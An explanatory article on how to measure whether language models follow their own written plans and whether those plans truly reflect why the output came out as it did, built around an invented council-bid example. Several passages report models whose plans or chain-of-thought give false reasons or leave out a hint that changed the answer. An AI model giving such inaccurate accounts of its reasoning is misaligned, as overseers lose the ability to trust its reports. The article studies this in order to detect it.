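# Plan adherence and plan faithfulness in language models

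## Explicit plans, hidden states and how they are studied

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Before a long piece of writing, it often produces a plan, either because the user asks for one or because its developers trained it to. *Plan adherence* is the degree to which the output matches the content and order of the plan. *Plan faithfulness* is the degree to which the plan produced, or accurately reports, the choices that shaped the output. A reader can judge adherence by comparing the two texts, but judging faithfulness requires further evidence because it depends on what happened inside the model.

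Suppose a town council has two bids for the same contract, and a clerk pastes both into a language model and asks for a report. The model first writes a four-line outline: describe the bids, compare prices, compare track records, recommend Bid A. The report has those four parts in that order and recommends Bid A, so it adheres fully to the plan.

Suppose a councillor wants to know how the model came to pick Bid A. The model may have settled on Bid A while writing the fourth line of the outline. The prompt's wording may already have made Bid A all but certain, so that the outline only recorded the result. Or the report might have ended with Bid A whatever the outline contained. The recommendation is a *consequential choice*, meaning a feature of the output that matters to the reader and could have been different. What can the councillor learn from the outline about where that choice came from?

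### From prompt to report, one token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They generate output one token at a time, left to right, as Stanford's *Introduction to Large Language Models* describes. At each step, the model processes all the text so far (the bids, the clerk's request and whatever it has already written) and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random, which is called *sampling*. It then adds the token to the text and the process repeats. With the randomness turned off, the software always takes the token with the highest score, which is called *greedy decoding*.

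Between the incoming text and the scores lie many layers of computation. At each token and each layer the model computes a vector, a long list of numbers, and this vector is the *hidden state*. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each hidden state. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds two things to the vector it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write this roughly as

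new state = old state + attention + MLP

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, which is how an outline can influence a report. When the model is about to complete the sentence "The council should accept Bid", attention can carry information forward from the "A" in the fourth line of the outline or from the prices in the original bids. Both remain available at every step, and nothing in the architecture gives the outline priority.

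Attention in these models only runs backwards, so the hidden state at any position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) relied on this property in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* to reconstruct prompts from hidden states token by token. If the council's clerk runs the same prompt twice and gets Bid A the first time and Bid B the second, the hidden states at the end of the prompt were the same in both runs, so the first run had no leaning towards A that the second lacked. The runs differ only because sampling produced different tokens, starting at the point where the two outlines diverge.

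Hangman is a good test of this because the host has to pick a secret word and stick to it while the other player guesses letters. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) proved that a chat model with access only to the public conversation cannot both keep the word secret and answer consistently. If two words still fit the letters on the board, the model's next reply comes from the same probability distribution whichever of them is supposed to be the secret. They also tested this in practice by branching conversations from a shared history. One branch asked the model to reveal its word, and others asked whether the secret was a different word that fitted equally well. Standard chat models failed the test regardless of size.

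The same holds for the bids. At any point in the text, the model may lean towards A, but that leaning follows from the tokens so far, and it is the same in every run that arrives by the same tokens. (For "reasoning" models, which write out a long working before they answer, the working counts among the tokens even if the clerk never sees it.)

In practice, the same prompt can give slightly different results from run to run. The AI company Thinking Machines explained in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that servers process many users' requests in batches, and that the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through the small model Qwen3-8B under five batch conditions, using greedy decoding. With eight copies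 of the prompt in the batch, the output differed from the stand-alone run starting at token 58, while the other three conditions matched it. Rounding can therefore change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. But it gives the model no place to store a decision, and researchers who control their own hardware can hold it constant.

### The forms a plan can take

An *explicit plan* is any text a model writes before its output to describe what the output will contain or do. An outline like the council's is the most familiar kind. A plan can also be a list of questions and answers for the text to cover. An AI agent, which is a model that acts through software tools, may write a numbered list of steps before working on any files.

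Older systems used more compact plans. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, trained models to begin each summary with an "entity chain", which lists, in order, the names, dates and numbers that the summary will mention. For an article about a Disney film, the chain is "Frozen, Disney, Princess Anna, Kristoff, Snow Queen Elsa". The two-sentence summary that follows mentions them in that order.

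The mathematics of this set-up applies well beyond summaries. Call the document *d*, the chain *c* and the summary *s*. The model first draws a chain from the distribution p(*c* | *d*), and then a summary from p(*s* | *c*, *d*). The summary depends directly on the document as well as on the chain, so information can get from the document to the summary without passing through the plan. A *bypass path* is a causal route from the prompt to the output that does not go through the plan's text. Narayan and colleagues acknowledged that nothing strictly constrained the summary to its chain. They hoped the two would match because every chain in the training data came from the summary next to it. The council's report also has a bypass path, since the model can still attend to the two bids while it writes.

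### Three routes to Bid A

The councillor's question can now be more precise. There are three routes by which the choice of Bid A can reach the report.

The model's processing of the prompt may fix the choice before the model writes a word, which is called *pre-commitment*. If Bid A is much cheaper, or if the clerk's wording happens to favour it, almost every continuation may end with Bid A. The fourth line of the outline then states the outcome correctly, but deleting that line might not change the outcome.

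The plan may instead determine the recommendation. Suppose the bids are close, and at the end of the outline's fourth line the model assigns a probability of 55% to "A" and 45% to "B". Sampling produces "A", which becomes part of the text the model attends to, and the report argues for Bid A. If sampling had produced "B", the report would have argued for Bid B. The outline did produce the recommendation, but chance decided between the bids, rather than merit. The decisive token may also come earlier and look unimportant. For example, an outline that puts price before track record could shift the odds well before the fourth line.

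Finally, the model may make the choice while writing the report. This is obvious when the outline ends with "make a recommendation" without naming a bid. But even when the outline names Bid A, the model may still work through the bids again as it writes the comparison, and choose Bid A on that basis. The choice can form in the words of the report or in hidden states slightly ahead of them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a small example of the second possibility. When the model Qwen3-14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is", it writes "an" rather than "a" partly because its hidden states already represent the word "accountant". A reader of the text cannot see this representation. It is a *latent plan*, which is a hidden-state representation of later output that helps to cause that output and the words leading up to it.

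The routes can also combine, as when a prompt makes Bid A likely and the outline makes it nearly certain. They are hard to tell apart because they can all produce the same two texts, an outline that ends with Bid A and a report that recommends it. To distinguish them, researchers have to change something and watch the result, or look at the hidden states.

### Probes, patching and steering

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from hidden states. For the council's problem, they could collect reports on many pairs of bids, save the hidden state at the end of each prompt, and train the probe to predict which bid the report will recommend. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes to study rhyming couplets. They gave models a first line, such as one ending in "fright", and trained probes to predict the second line's rhyme word from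 the hidden state at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The rhyme word came eight tokens later on average. The probes predicted it far better than comparable probes predicted a token eight places ahead in ordinary text, where accuracy was no better than guessing from word frequencies.

*Activation patching* is an intervention in which researchers run the model on two prompts, replace a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from the other, and let the computation continue. They then measure how much the output changes, for example by comparing the gap between the scores for "A" and "B" with and without the replacement. Ma and Rui used pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". When they copied a hidden state from the end of the "fear" line into the "fright" run, the model completed the couplet with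 "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear" even though the prompt still contained "fright".

Patching in different directions tests different things and can give different results. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that moving a state from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while moving a corrupted state into a normal run tests whether the original state was necessary to maintain it.

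*Steering* adds a vector to the hidden states to push the model towards a given output. A common way to compute the vector is to average the hidden states over many prompts that lead to one behaviour, do the same for the opposite behaviour, and subtract one average from the other. Researchers then multiply the difference by a number that sets the strength of the push, and add it while the model is writing. If the output changes as expected, the vector has a causal influence on it. However, Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector can affect several features at once, or work through pathways that do not correspond to any clean mechanism. A vector that switches the model's recommendation from Bid A to Bid B shows that the choice can be changed from that point in the network, but the model may ordinarily make the choice elsewhere.

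### Why reading information is not enough

Probes have a different weakness, which is that they can detect information in a hidden state that the model never uses. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose a hidden state holds a label Z, either 0 or 1, and the model computes two scores from it, 0 for the first answer and Z − 2 for the second. The second score is always −2 or −1, so greedy decoding always picks the first answer. A probe would recover Z perfectly even though Z never changes the answer.

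Real hidden states contain a lot of such information. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, for essentially all settings of a transformer's weights, different prompts lead to different hidden states at the last token, so that one state in principle identifies the whole prompt. If the prices in the bids are enough to predict the recommendation, a sufficiently powerful probe could extract the prices and compare them itself, even if the model had not. This is why researchers prefer simple probes. They also train the same probe on randomly assigned labels as a check, because high accuracy on those labels comes from the probe's own capacity.

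A model's future tokens can be predictable even when the model isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no plan.

The couplet experiments show that, in full-sized models, probes alone can wrongly suggest a plan at the line break. Probes found information about the coming rhyme there in the largest model of each of the three families that Ma and Rui tested. But when they patched the hidden state at the line break, only Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, regularly switched to the other rhyme, in 63% of completions at the most effective layer. The figure was close to zero for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept relying on the last word of the first line. Steering showed the same pattern.

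Probes can also miss information that affects a model's output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a model that counts objects in images. In its middle layers, patching the state of a single object could change the count, although probes could barely read the count from those states. In the final layers, probes read the count with over 90% accuracy, but patching had no effect. Although the model was small and handled only images, the result shows that a failed probe does not rule out a causal role.

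In the council's case, a probe that decodes "Bid A" from the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt would be good reason to suspect that the model chose the bid before writing the outline, but it would not show that the outline had no effect on the answer. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) treats such results as evidence only about timing unless a successful intervention supports them, which seems right.

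## Plan adherence as a match between two texts

Plan adherence is a match between two texts, so a person or a program can score it without access to the model. The score doesn't depend on how the texts came about. If the clerk had written the report by hand and then summarised it as an outline, the two would match just as well.

### Coverage, order and exclusivity

A report can omit an item in the outline, cover the items in a different order, or add something important that the outline doesn't mention. These failures are worth scoring separately because a text can do well on one measure and badly on another.

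*Coverage* is the share of planned items that appear in the output:

coverage = planned items that appear ÷ all planned items

*Order* compares every pair of planned items that appear in the output:

order = (pairs in the planned order − pairs in reverse order) ÷ all pairs

Statisticians call this formula Kendall's tau. *The Power of Summary-Source Alignments* (2024) used it to compare a predicted ordering of facts with the correct one. Tau equals 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

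*Exclusivity* is the share of the output's consequential choices that the plan already contains:

exclusivity = consequential choices stated in the plan ÷ all consequential choices in the output

The formula counts only consequential choices because an output is nearly always longer than its plan, so almost every sentence adds some detail.

Suppose the council's four-line outline is the same as before, but the report discusses track records before prices instead of after. It also advises the council to cut the contract from five years to two. The report still covers all four items, so coverage is 4/4. Of the six pairs of items, five are in the planned order and one is reversed, so the order score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The report makes two consequential choices, the bid and the length of the contract, and only the bid was in the outline, so exclusivity is 1/2. A councillor who heard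 only that the report covered the whole outline would not know that it also recommends a shorter contract.

To apply the formulas, the scorer has to judge what counts as one item and which choices matter. Splitting "compare prices and track records" into two items can change the coverage score even when both texts stay the same.

Published scoring instructions often merge the measures or leave one out. In work on AI agents, the output being scored is a record of actions. The instructions in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) reserve the lowest score, zero, for agents that omit several planned steps, perform them out of order or replace them with unplanned actions, so a zero doesn't show which of these happened. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), extra actions don't lower the score unless they replace or prevent a planned step. An agent that completed its whole plan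 and also emailed both bidders could get full marks. That may be reasonable for agents, which often need to retry or look things up, but the same rule applied to the council's report would ignore the shorter contract.

### The blueprint study

Narayan, Maynez and colleagues at Google made an early and unusually detailed attempt to measure adherence. In *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (2022), they trained models to write a list of questions and answers, called a blueprint, before each summary. The blueprint was meant to determine what the summary would say and in what order.

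Their training data contained source documents and summaries but no plans, so they created plans from the summaries. Software picked out noun phrases and names as possible answers, and a question-generation model wrote a question for each one. For a short summary about the Shelby Mustang, a sports car, this produced 18 question-answer pairs. The researchers then had a model answer each question from the text and discarded those where its answer differed. For example, a question about the last year in which Shelby American built the car was paired with the answer 1970, but the correct answer was 1968.

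Next, they split the summary into single claims. For each claim, they kept the question-answer pair whose answer came last in the claim, because sentences tend to put new information at the end. They then repeatedly picked the pair that shared the most words with the part of the summary not yet covered, and sorted the chosen pairs by where their answers appeared. This left four of the 18 pairs. In one, the question was what the Shelby Mustang was revived as, and the answer was "a new high-performance model".

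Narayan and colleagues compared several ways of using these blueprints:

- The end-to-end variant writes the whole blueprint and then the summary.
- The iterative variant writes the questions and answers for one sentence, then the sentence, and so on.
- The two-stage variant uses one model to write the blueprint and another to write the summary.
- The multitask variant writes only the answers before the summary, and generates the questions in a separate pass.

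All of them also use the source documents while writing the summary, so all of them have a bypass path.

To score adherence, which they called grounding, the researchers gave each summary to a question-answering model and asked it the questions from that summary's blueprint. They compared the model's answers with the blueprint's using an F1 score, which combines the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the blueprint's answer with the share of the blueprint's words that the model recovers. If the blueprint's answer is "1965 to 1968" and the model answers "1965", the first share is 1 and the second is 1/3, which gives an F1 of 0.5. The grounding score is the average F1 over all the questions.

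They also calculated ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. The three datasets were AQuaMuSe (long answers to search queries), WikiCatSum (opening sections of Wikipedia articles) and SummScreen-FD (summaries of television episodes). Each cell in the table shows grounding first and ROUGE second.

| Variant | AQuaMuSe | WikiCatSum | SummScreen-FD |
|---|---|---|---|
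| End-to-end | 69.53 / 58.96 | 82.88 / 39.78 | 54.53 / 28.22 |
| Iterative | 69.37 / 56.48 | 80.35 / 39.53 | 70.83 / 29.86 |
| Two-stage | 64.22 / 46.34 | 79.48 / 37.84 | 54.22 / 19.07 |
| Multitask | 52.01 / 59.24 | 62.14 / 42.34 | 21.15 / 31.88 |

The multitask variant had the lowest grounding and the highest ROUGE on every dataset. On WikiCatSum its grounding was more than 20 points below that of the end-to-end variant, yet its summaries were closer to the reference texts. A variant can therefore follow its plans less closely and still produce better summaries, at least as measured by ROUGE.

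The low grounding arises because the multitask variant writes a summary from a list of answers, such as "Ford" and "2005", without questions to fix what those answers refer to. It generates the questions later from the source documents and the answers, without using the summary. The summary can therefore include "2005" in a statement that doesn't answer the generated question, and the question-answering model will then fail to find the planned answer. In one summary of an episode of *CSI*, the multitask variant named "Jackpot's pretzels", a restaurant, as the killer.

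Leaving out the questions probably raised ROUGE by saving space for the summary. Adding full blueprints more than doubled the length of what the models had to write, and Narayan and colleagues capped the output at 512 tokens. On SummScreen-FD, where the average blueprint had 28 question-answer pairs, the end-to-end variant sometimes had little room left for the summary.

Trained annotators also compared 100 summaries per dataset with their blueprints. They marked which pairs were missing from each summary, a rough measure of coverage, and which pairs it contradicted. They also rated how much new information it contained on a scale from 1 to 3, a rough measure of exclusivity. On WikiCatSum, only 5.8% of the planned pairs were missing from the multitask summaries, compared with 2.0% for the end-to-end variant. This gap is much smaller than one would expect from the grounding scores, perhaps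 because F1 penalizes wording differences that a human reader would accept. On SummScreen-FD, the human ratings confirmed the problem, with 63% of the pairs missing from the multitask summaries, compared with 12% for the iterative variant.

The annotators also rated the reference summaries, alongside the blueprints that the researchers had extracted from them. On WikiCatSum, these summaries scored highest for new information (2.02), because filtering had removed so much from the blueprints that none covered everything in its summary. Neither the grounding score nor the human ratings measured order, so a summary with its sentences shuffled could have scored about as well.

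Narayan and colleagues wrote that blueprints provide "a comprehensive explanation for model predictions", arguing that an error in the plan will lead to an error in the summary. Their grounding scores don't test this claim, because they measure whether the summary matches the plan, not whether the plan caused it. The claim is also doubtful for the multitask variant on television episodes. If most planned pairs never appear in the summary, most errors in those pairs won't appear there either.

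### Language models as judges

Most recent studies use a language model to score adherence directly. For *LongEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 166 research papers, blog posts and Wikipedia articles, and used the open model Qwen2.5-72B to condense each section into a plan of four or five sentences. Models then wrote new texts from these plans, section by section, and a judge model scored how well each section followed its plan. For research papers, Qwen2.5-72B scored 88 out of 100, GPT-4o 87 and the much smaller Llama3.2-1B 71. The models were following summaries of existing texts rather than their own outlines, but the judge's task is the same in both cases.

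Wu and colleagues also tested the judge by replacing some of Qwen2.5-72B's sections with sections from other generated texts. The score fell from 88 to 69 with half of the sections replaced, and to 52 with 90% replaced. They took this as evidence that the judge works. It does respond to mismatches, but 52 is a high score for a text with 90% of its sections taken from elsewhere. If the remaining original sections still averaged 88, the replacements must have averaged about 48. The useful part of the scale therefore runs from roughly 48 to 88, and Llama3.2-1B's score of 71 is a little more than halfway up that range.

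*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns a prompt into a short preview, the preview into a plan for the whole book, and the plan into chapters. For original fiction, the preview scored 93.7% for following the prompt, the book plan 54.2% for following the preview, and the first chapter 39.2% for following the book plan. For fan fiction, the scores were 86.0%, 28.1% and 31.1%. The percentages are converted from ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, where 1 counts as 0%, so 39.2% is a rating of about 3.4.

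The result depends heavily on which plan a chapter is compared with. Zierstek and colleagues also compared each chapter with its own, more detailed chapter plan. Across all the prompts, first chapters scored 73.1%, and later chapters generally scored lower. A first chapter has no reason to include everything in a plan for the whole book, so the 39.2% is probably due partly to the choice of plan rather than to a failure by the model.

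Song (2026), in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, examined whether systems that make better outlines also produce better writing. Seven long-form writing systems outlined existing material at three lengths, from one chapter to a whole book. A judge model rated the outlines against the original material, then separately rated the texts that the systems wrote from them. The two rankings correlated only moderately, at about 0.45 to 0.58. A single prompt with no planning stage ranked last for outlines overall but first on one of the two writing scales.

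Song didn't measure how closely each text followed its outline, so when a good outline led to a weak text, the cause could be poor adherence or bad writing. Song also had only six writing samples and four human-scored examples for checking the judge, so the evidence is weak.

In Song's study the same model wrote and judged the texts, and in *LongEval* Qwen2.5-72B wrote the plans, judged the results and was one of the models tested as writers. This is a concern because judge models tend to rate their own output higher. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that this bias was stronger when generated summaries shared fewer phrases with summaries written by people. Using a judge from a different model family would be a sensible precaution.

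### Vague plans, copied plans and shared wording

Some plans are so vague that they are almost impossible to violate. If the council's outline is "introduce the issue, discuss the options, conclude", nearly any competent report will cover every item in order. Exclusivity reveals this problem if the scorer is strict about what the plan contains. For example, "make a recommendation" doesn't specify Bid A, so a report that picks Bid A has made a consequential choice outside the plan, and it gets a coverage of 1 and an exclusivity of 0. If the scorer accepts the general phrase as a match for the specific choice, the report gets perfect but uninformative scores on both measures.

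A plan can also be specific without adding anything to the prompt. Suppose the clerk asks for a report that describes the bids, compares prices, compares track records and recommends the cheaper bid. The model repeats these instructions as its outline and then writes the report. Adherence is high, but any report that followed the clerk's instructions would have matched this outline, whether or not the model had written it first.

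Judges can also be wrong about whether a text follows its plan. *RAVEL* (2026), a framework for evaluating generated text, has its judge assess "outline fidelity" by the coverage of key points such as years, names and philosophies. A report could mention Bid A, the prices and the track records and still recommend Bid B. A judge that mainly looked for shared wording would give that report a high score.

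There is some evidence that judges do this. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) studied models that rate how relevant a passage is to a search query. The models tended to give scores that were too high, and direct repetition of the query's words influenced them strongly. But in *BenGER* (2026), a study of answers to German legal problems, the judge gave less credit than human graders who worked blind to answers that shared a lot of wording with the model solution. Neither study tested outlines, so the direction of the bias there is unknown.

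A researcher can test a judge by changing "accept Bid A" to "accept Bid B" in a report that otherwise follows its outline. If the score barely changes, the judge isn't checking whether the recommendation matches the outline. Asking the judge for a yes or no on each planned item may also help, since *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* found less inflation in yes-or-no judgements than in graded ones.

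*StoryEngine* (Wang, Wang and Jin, 2026) builds stronger safeguards into a test of plans for short videos. The judge looks for ten required events in each plan, but its list also contains six events from other stories. A match counts as clear only if the judge supports it with a quotation that occurs in the plan. Events that the judge reports in more than half of the shots get only partial credit, and the final score is corrected for any credit given to the six false events. The test compares a plan with the user's request, not a finished video with its plan, but the same safeguards would work for outlines and reports.

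### A plan from another run

The false events in *StoryEngine* come from other stories, and the replacement sections in *LongEval* come from other texts. These controls show how highly a judge scores unrelated material, but not how much of a match comes from the prompt, because an unrelated text usually has a different prompt too. Measuring the prompt's contribution requires a comparison with another plan that the same model wrote for the same prompt.

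Suppose a researcher runs the clerk's prompt twice with sampling turned on and gets two outlines and two reports. The first report matches 80% of its own outline and 70% of the second outline. The 70% includes everything the two runs have in common: the clerk's instructions, the usual structure of such reports, the model's habits and any credit the judge gives too easily. Only the other 10 percentage points are specific to the report's own plan.

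specific adherence = match with own plan − average match with plans from other runs

The 10-point difference comes entirely from the items that the two outlines don't share. Suppose each outline has ten items, six of which appear in both, and the report covers all six. It also covers two of the four items found only in its own outline, for a score of 8 out of 10, and one of the four found only in the other outline, for 7 out of 10. On the items that differ, the report matches its own plan half of the time and the other plan a quarter of the time. It still matches its own plan better, but the match is weaker than 80% suggests.

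One pair of runs is too few, since the result depends on which outline serves as the control. A researcher would average over many runs and keep the outlines similar in length and detail, because vague items are easier to match. Sampling has to stay on, because under greedy decoding the outlines would normally be identical and the difference would be zero whatever the report contained. The plan can have affected the report even when the difference is small, because an item that appears in every outline and every report cancels out in the subtraction, even if the report included it because of the outline.

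The average can also hide the choice the councillor cares about. If one outline recommends Bid A and the other Bid B, that disagreement is one item out of ten and counts no more than the position of a background paragraph. To study the recommendation, the researcher should score that item alone, using pairs of runs whose outlines disagree about it.

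## Plan faithfulness as a claim about causes

The councillor who asks how the model came to pick Bid A wants an explanation, and an explanation can be good in more than one way.

### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties of explanations that researchers often conflated. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unrelated to how the model made the prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

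An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights the words supposedly behind each answer, but actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because wrong answers would come with odd-looking explanations, but the highlights would not show how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human ratings of an explanation's quality should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people could recognise a faithful explanation only if they already understood the model.

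The council's outline is very plausible, since a careful official would describe the bids, compare them and then recommend one. But it would look just as plausible if the clerk's wording had already determined the recommendation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find some input where the explanation doesn't match the process. They wanted researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or kind of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes this measurement as an open problem, because nobody can observe the process directly and the available substitutes for direct observation rest on different assumptions.

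An outline can cause the recommendation as well as describe it, whereas the explanations Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind only describe a decision.

### Production, accurate report and completeness

Plan faithfulness combines three requirements:

- *Production*: the choice depends on the plan's text. With the same prompt and a different plan, the choice would have been different, or at least less likely.
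- *Accurate report*: if the model made the choice before writing the plan, the plan states that choice, and any reasons it gives are the real ones.
- *Completeness*: no consequential choice is missing from the plan.

A plan can meet the production requirement but fail another by giving a false reason for the output. Suppose the bids are close, and the outline ends with "recommend Bid A, because it is cheaper". If someone changes this line to "recommend Bid B", the report recommends Bid B, so the plan meets the production requirement. But suppose the model tends to favour whichever bid comes first in the prompt. If the clerk had swapped the two prices, the outline would still have named Bid A and given some other reason, so the lower price was not why the model chose it.

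Now suppose the clerk mentions in the prompt that the council has always been happy with Bid A's firm, and this remark decides the recommendation. The outline ends with "recommend Bid A, in line with the council's good experience of the firm", which accurately states the reason. But the plan fails on production, because changing that line has no effect on the report. The remark also reaches the report along a bypass path.

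Both outlines are incomplete if the report also recommends a shorter contract. Completeness resembles exclusivity, but it is harder to score. Suppose the firm behind Bid A abandoned a similar contract last year, and the report leaves this out even though the bid documents mention it. The omission matters to the councillor, but a scorer who reads only the outline and the report won't notice it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argued that researchers often mistake incompleteness for a deeper kind of unfaithfulness. They studied chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured an option the model hadn't picked. When a hint changed a small model's answer, the reasoning omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. (Their automatic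 judge was poor at detecting mentions, so the exact share is uncertain.) A common test counts reasoning as unfaithful whenever it omits a hint that changed the answer.

When Zaman and Srivastava sampled the reasoning repeatedly, they were more likely to find a mention of the hint. For the small model Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it was close to 90%. The two other small models stayed below 50%, and extra samples hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or in the formatting of the examples. They took the increase as a sign that the reasoning had been incomplete rather than wrong. That may be true, but a councillor with a single outline still can't tell whether it leaves out an influence such as the clerk's remark.

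### When the plan records a choice already made

If an outline correctly records a pre-commitment to Bid A, is it faithful?

Jacovi and Goldberg's definition does not require an explanation to cause what it explains, so a plan can be faithful without causing the behavior it describes. Similarly, the minutes of a council meeting can be accurate even though writing them did not affect the council's decisions.

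Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, used a definition that gives the opposite answer. They studied models that fill in a checklist or rubric before reaching a verdict, and called a model faithful only if the verdict causally depends on what it filled in. Their reason was practical: a doctor who corrects an item on a diagnostic checklist expects the diagnosis to change accordingly. An accurate record with no influence on the diagnosis would be useless to that doctor. (In their tests, models often failed to update their verdicts after such edits.)

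Both definitions are reasonable, but they suit different people. An accurate record is enough for a councillor who wants to know where the recommendation came from. A clerk who plans to edit the plan's fourth line and get a report in favour of Bid B needs the plan to produce the report. Anyone who calls a plan faithful should therefore say which definition they mean.

Calling a plan an accurate report is also a claim about causes. It requires the plan to depend on the earlier choice and the reasons for it, whereas production requires the output to depend on the plan. Suppose a model ends every outline with "in line with the council's good experience of the firm". The phrase will sometimes be true, but only by luck, because the model writes it whatever settled the choice. If price had been decisive, the outline should have mentioned price.

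### Total, direct and indirect effects

The prompt (X) can influence the output (Y) through the plan (P), along the path X → P → Y, or bypass the plan, along the path X → Y. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to measure the two routes separately. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The drug's *total effect* is the difference in recovery between treating everyone and treating no one.

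To find the *natural direct effect*, one would give patients the drug but keep their aspirin intake at what it would be without the drug. To find the *natural indirect effect*, one would withhold the drug but give patients as much aspirin as they would have taken while on the drug.

The same definitions work for plans. Let x be a prompt with some feature, such as a hint, and x\* the same prompt without it. Write Y(x, P(x\*)) for the output when the model gets prompt x together with a plan from a run on x\*. With E for the average over many runs:

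total effect = E[Y(x, P(x))] − E[Y(x\*, P(x\*))]

natural direct effect = E[Y(x, P(x\*))] − E[Y(x\*, P(x\*))]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(x\*, P(x))] − E[Y(x\*, P(x\*))]

In medicine these quantities are hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without aspirin. Pearl showed that ordinary data are enough only under certain conditions, and the main worry is a hidden factor that affects both whether the patient takes aspirin and whether they recover. Language models are much easier to study because a researcher can run the prompt without the hint, paste in a plan from a hinted run, and let the model write the report. Hidden common causes are also less of a concern, as long as X includes the whole prompt and P includes everything the model wrote before the report.

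### A hint about Bid A

Suppose the clerk sometimes hints at a preference for Bid A and sometimes doesn't. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Plan names A | Report recommends A when plan names A | Report recommends A when plan names B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 90% | 95% | 70% |
| No hint | 20% | 60% | 10% |

For simplicity, a report counts as adhering to its plan if it recommends the same bid as the plan. With the hint, 88.5% of reports adhere (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30). Without it, 84% adhere (0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.90).

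With the hint, the report recommends Bid A with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.925. Without it, the probability is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.20. The total effect of the hint is the difference, 0.725.

One way to measure how much of the hint's effect goes through the plan is to leave the hint out of the prompt but use plans from hinted runs. The report then recommends Bid A with probability 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.55, which is 0.35 more than with unhinted plans. This increase is Pearl's natural indirect effect.

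One can also keep the hint in the prompt and use plans from unhinted runs. The probability is then 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.75. Using plans from hinted runs raises it to 0.925, so the hint's effect through the plan is only 0.175.

In both calculations, the share of plans that name Bid A rises from 20% to 90%, but this rise affects the report less when the hint is present. Without the hint, a plan that names A instead of B raises the probability of recommending A from 0.10 to 0.60. With the hint, it raises the probability only from 0.70 to 0.95, because the hint has already pushed most reports towards Bid A along the bypass path. So the plan contributes 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.35 without the hint and 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 with it.

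The natural direct effect is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. Adding the natural indirect effect of 0.35 gives 0.90, which is more than the total effect of 0.725. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change (here, removing the hint). That indirect effect is −0.175, so the total is 0.55 − (−0.175) = 0.725. The direct and indirect effects of the same change are guaranteed to add up to the total effect only in linear models, where the plan makes the same difference with or without the hint.

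Both figures are correct, but one attributes 48% of the hint's effect to the plan and the other 24%. A councillor whose report came from a hinted prompt probably wants the smaller figure, because it measures how much less likely the recommendation would have been if the model had planned as though there were no hint. The larger figure measures the effect the hinted plans could have on their own.

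In this example, adherence is higher with the hint, even though the plan then has half as much influence on the recommendation.

An indirect effect also differs from production. Suppose the plan names Bid A in half of all runs, with or without the hint, and the report always follows the plan. The hint's indirect effect is zero because it never changes the plan, yet the plan determines every recommendation. To measure production, a researcher should hold the prompt fixed and compare plans. In the table, that gives 0.25 with the hint and 0.50 without it.

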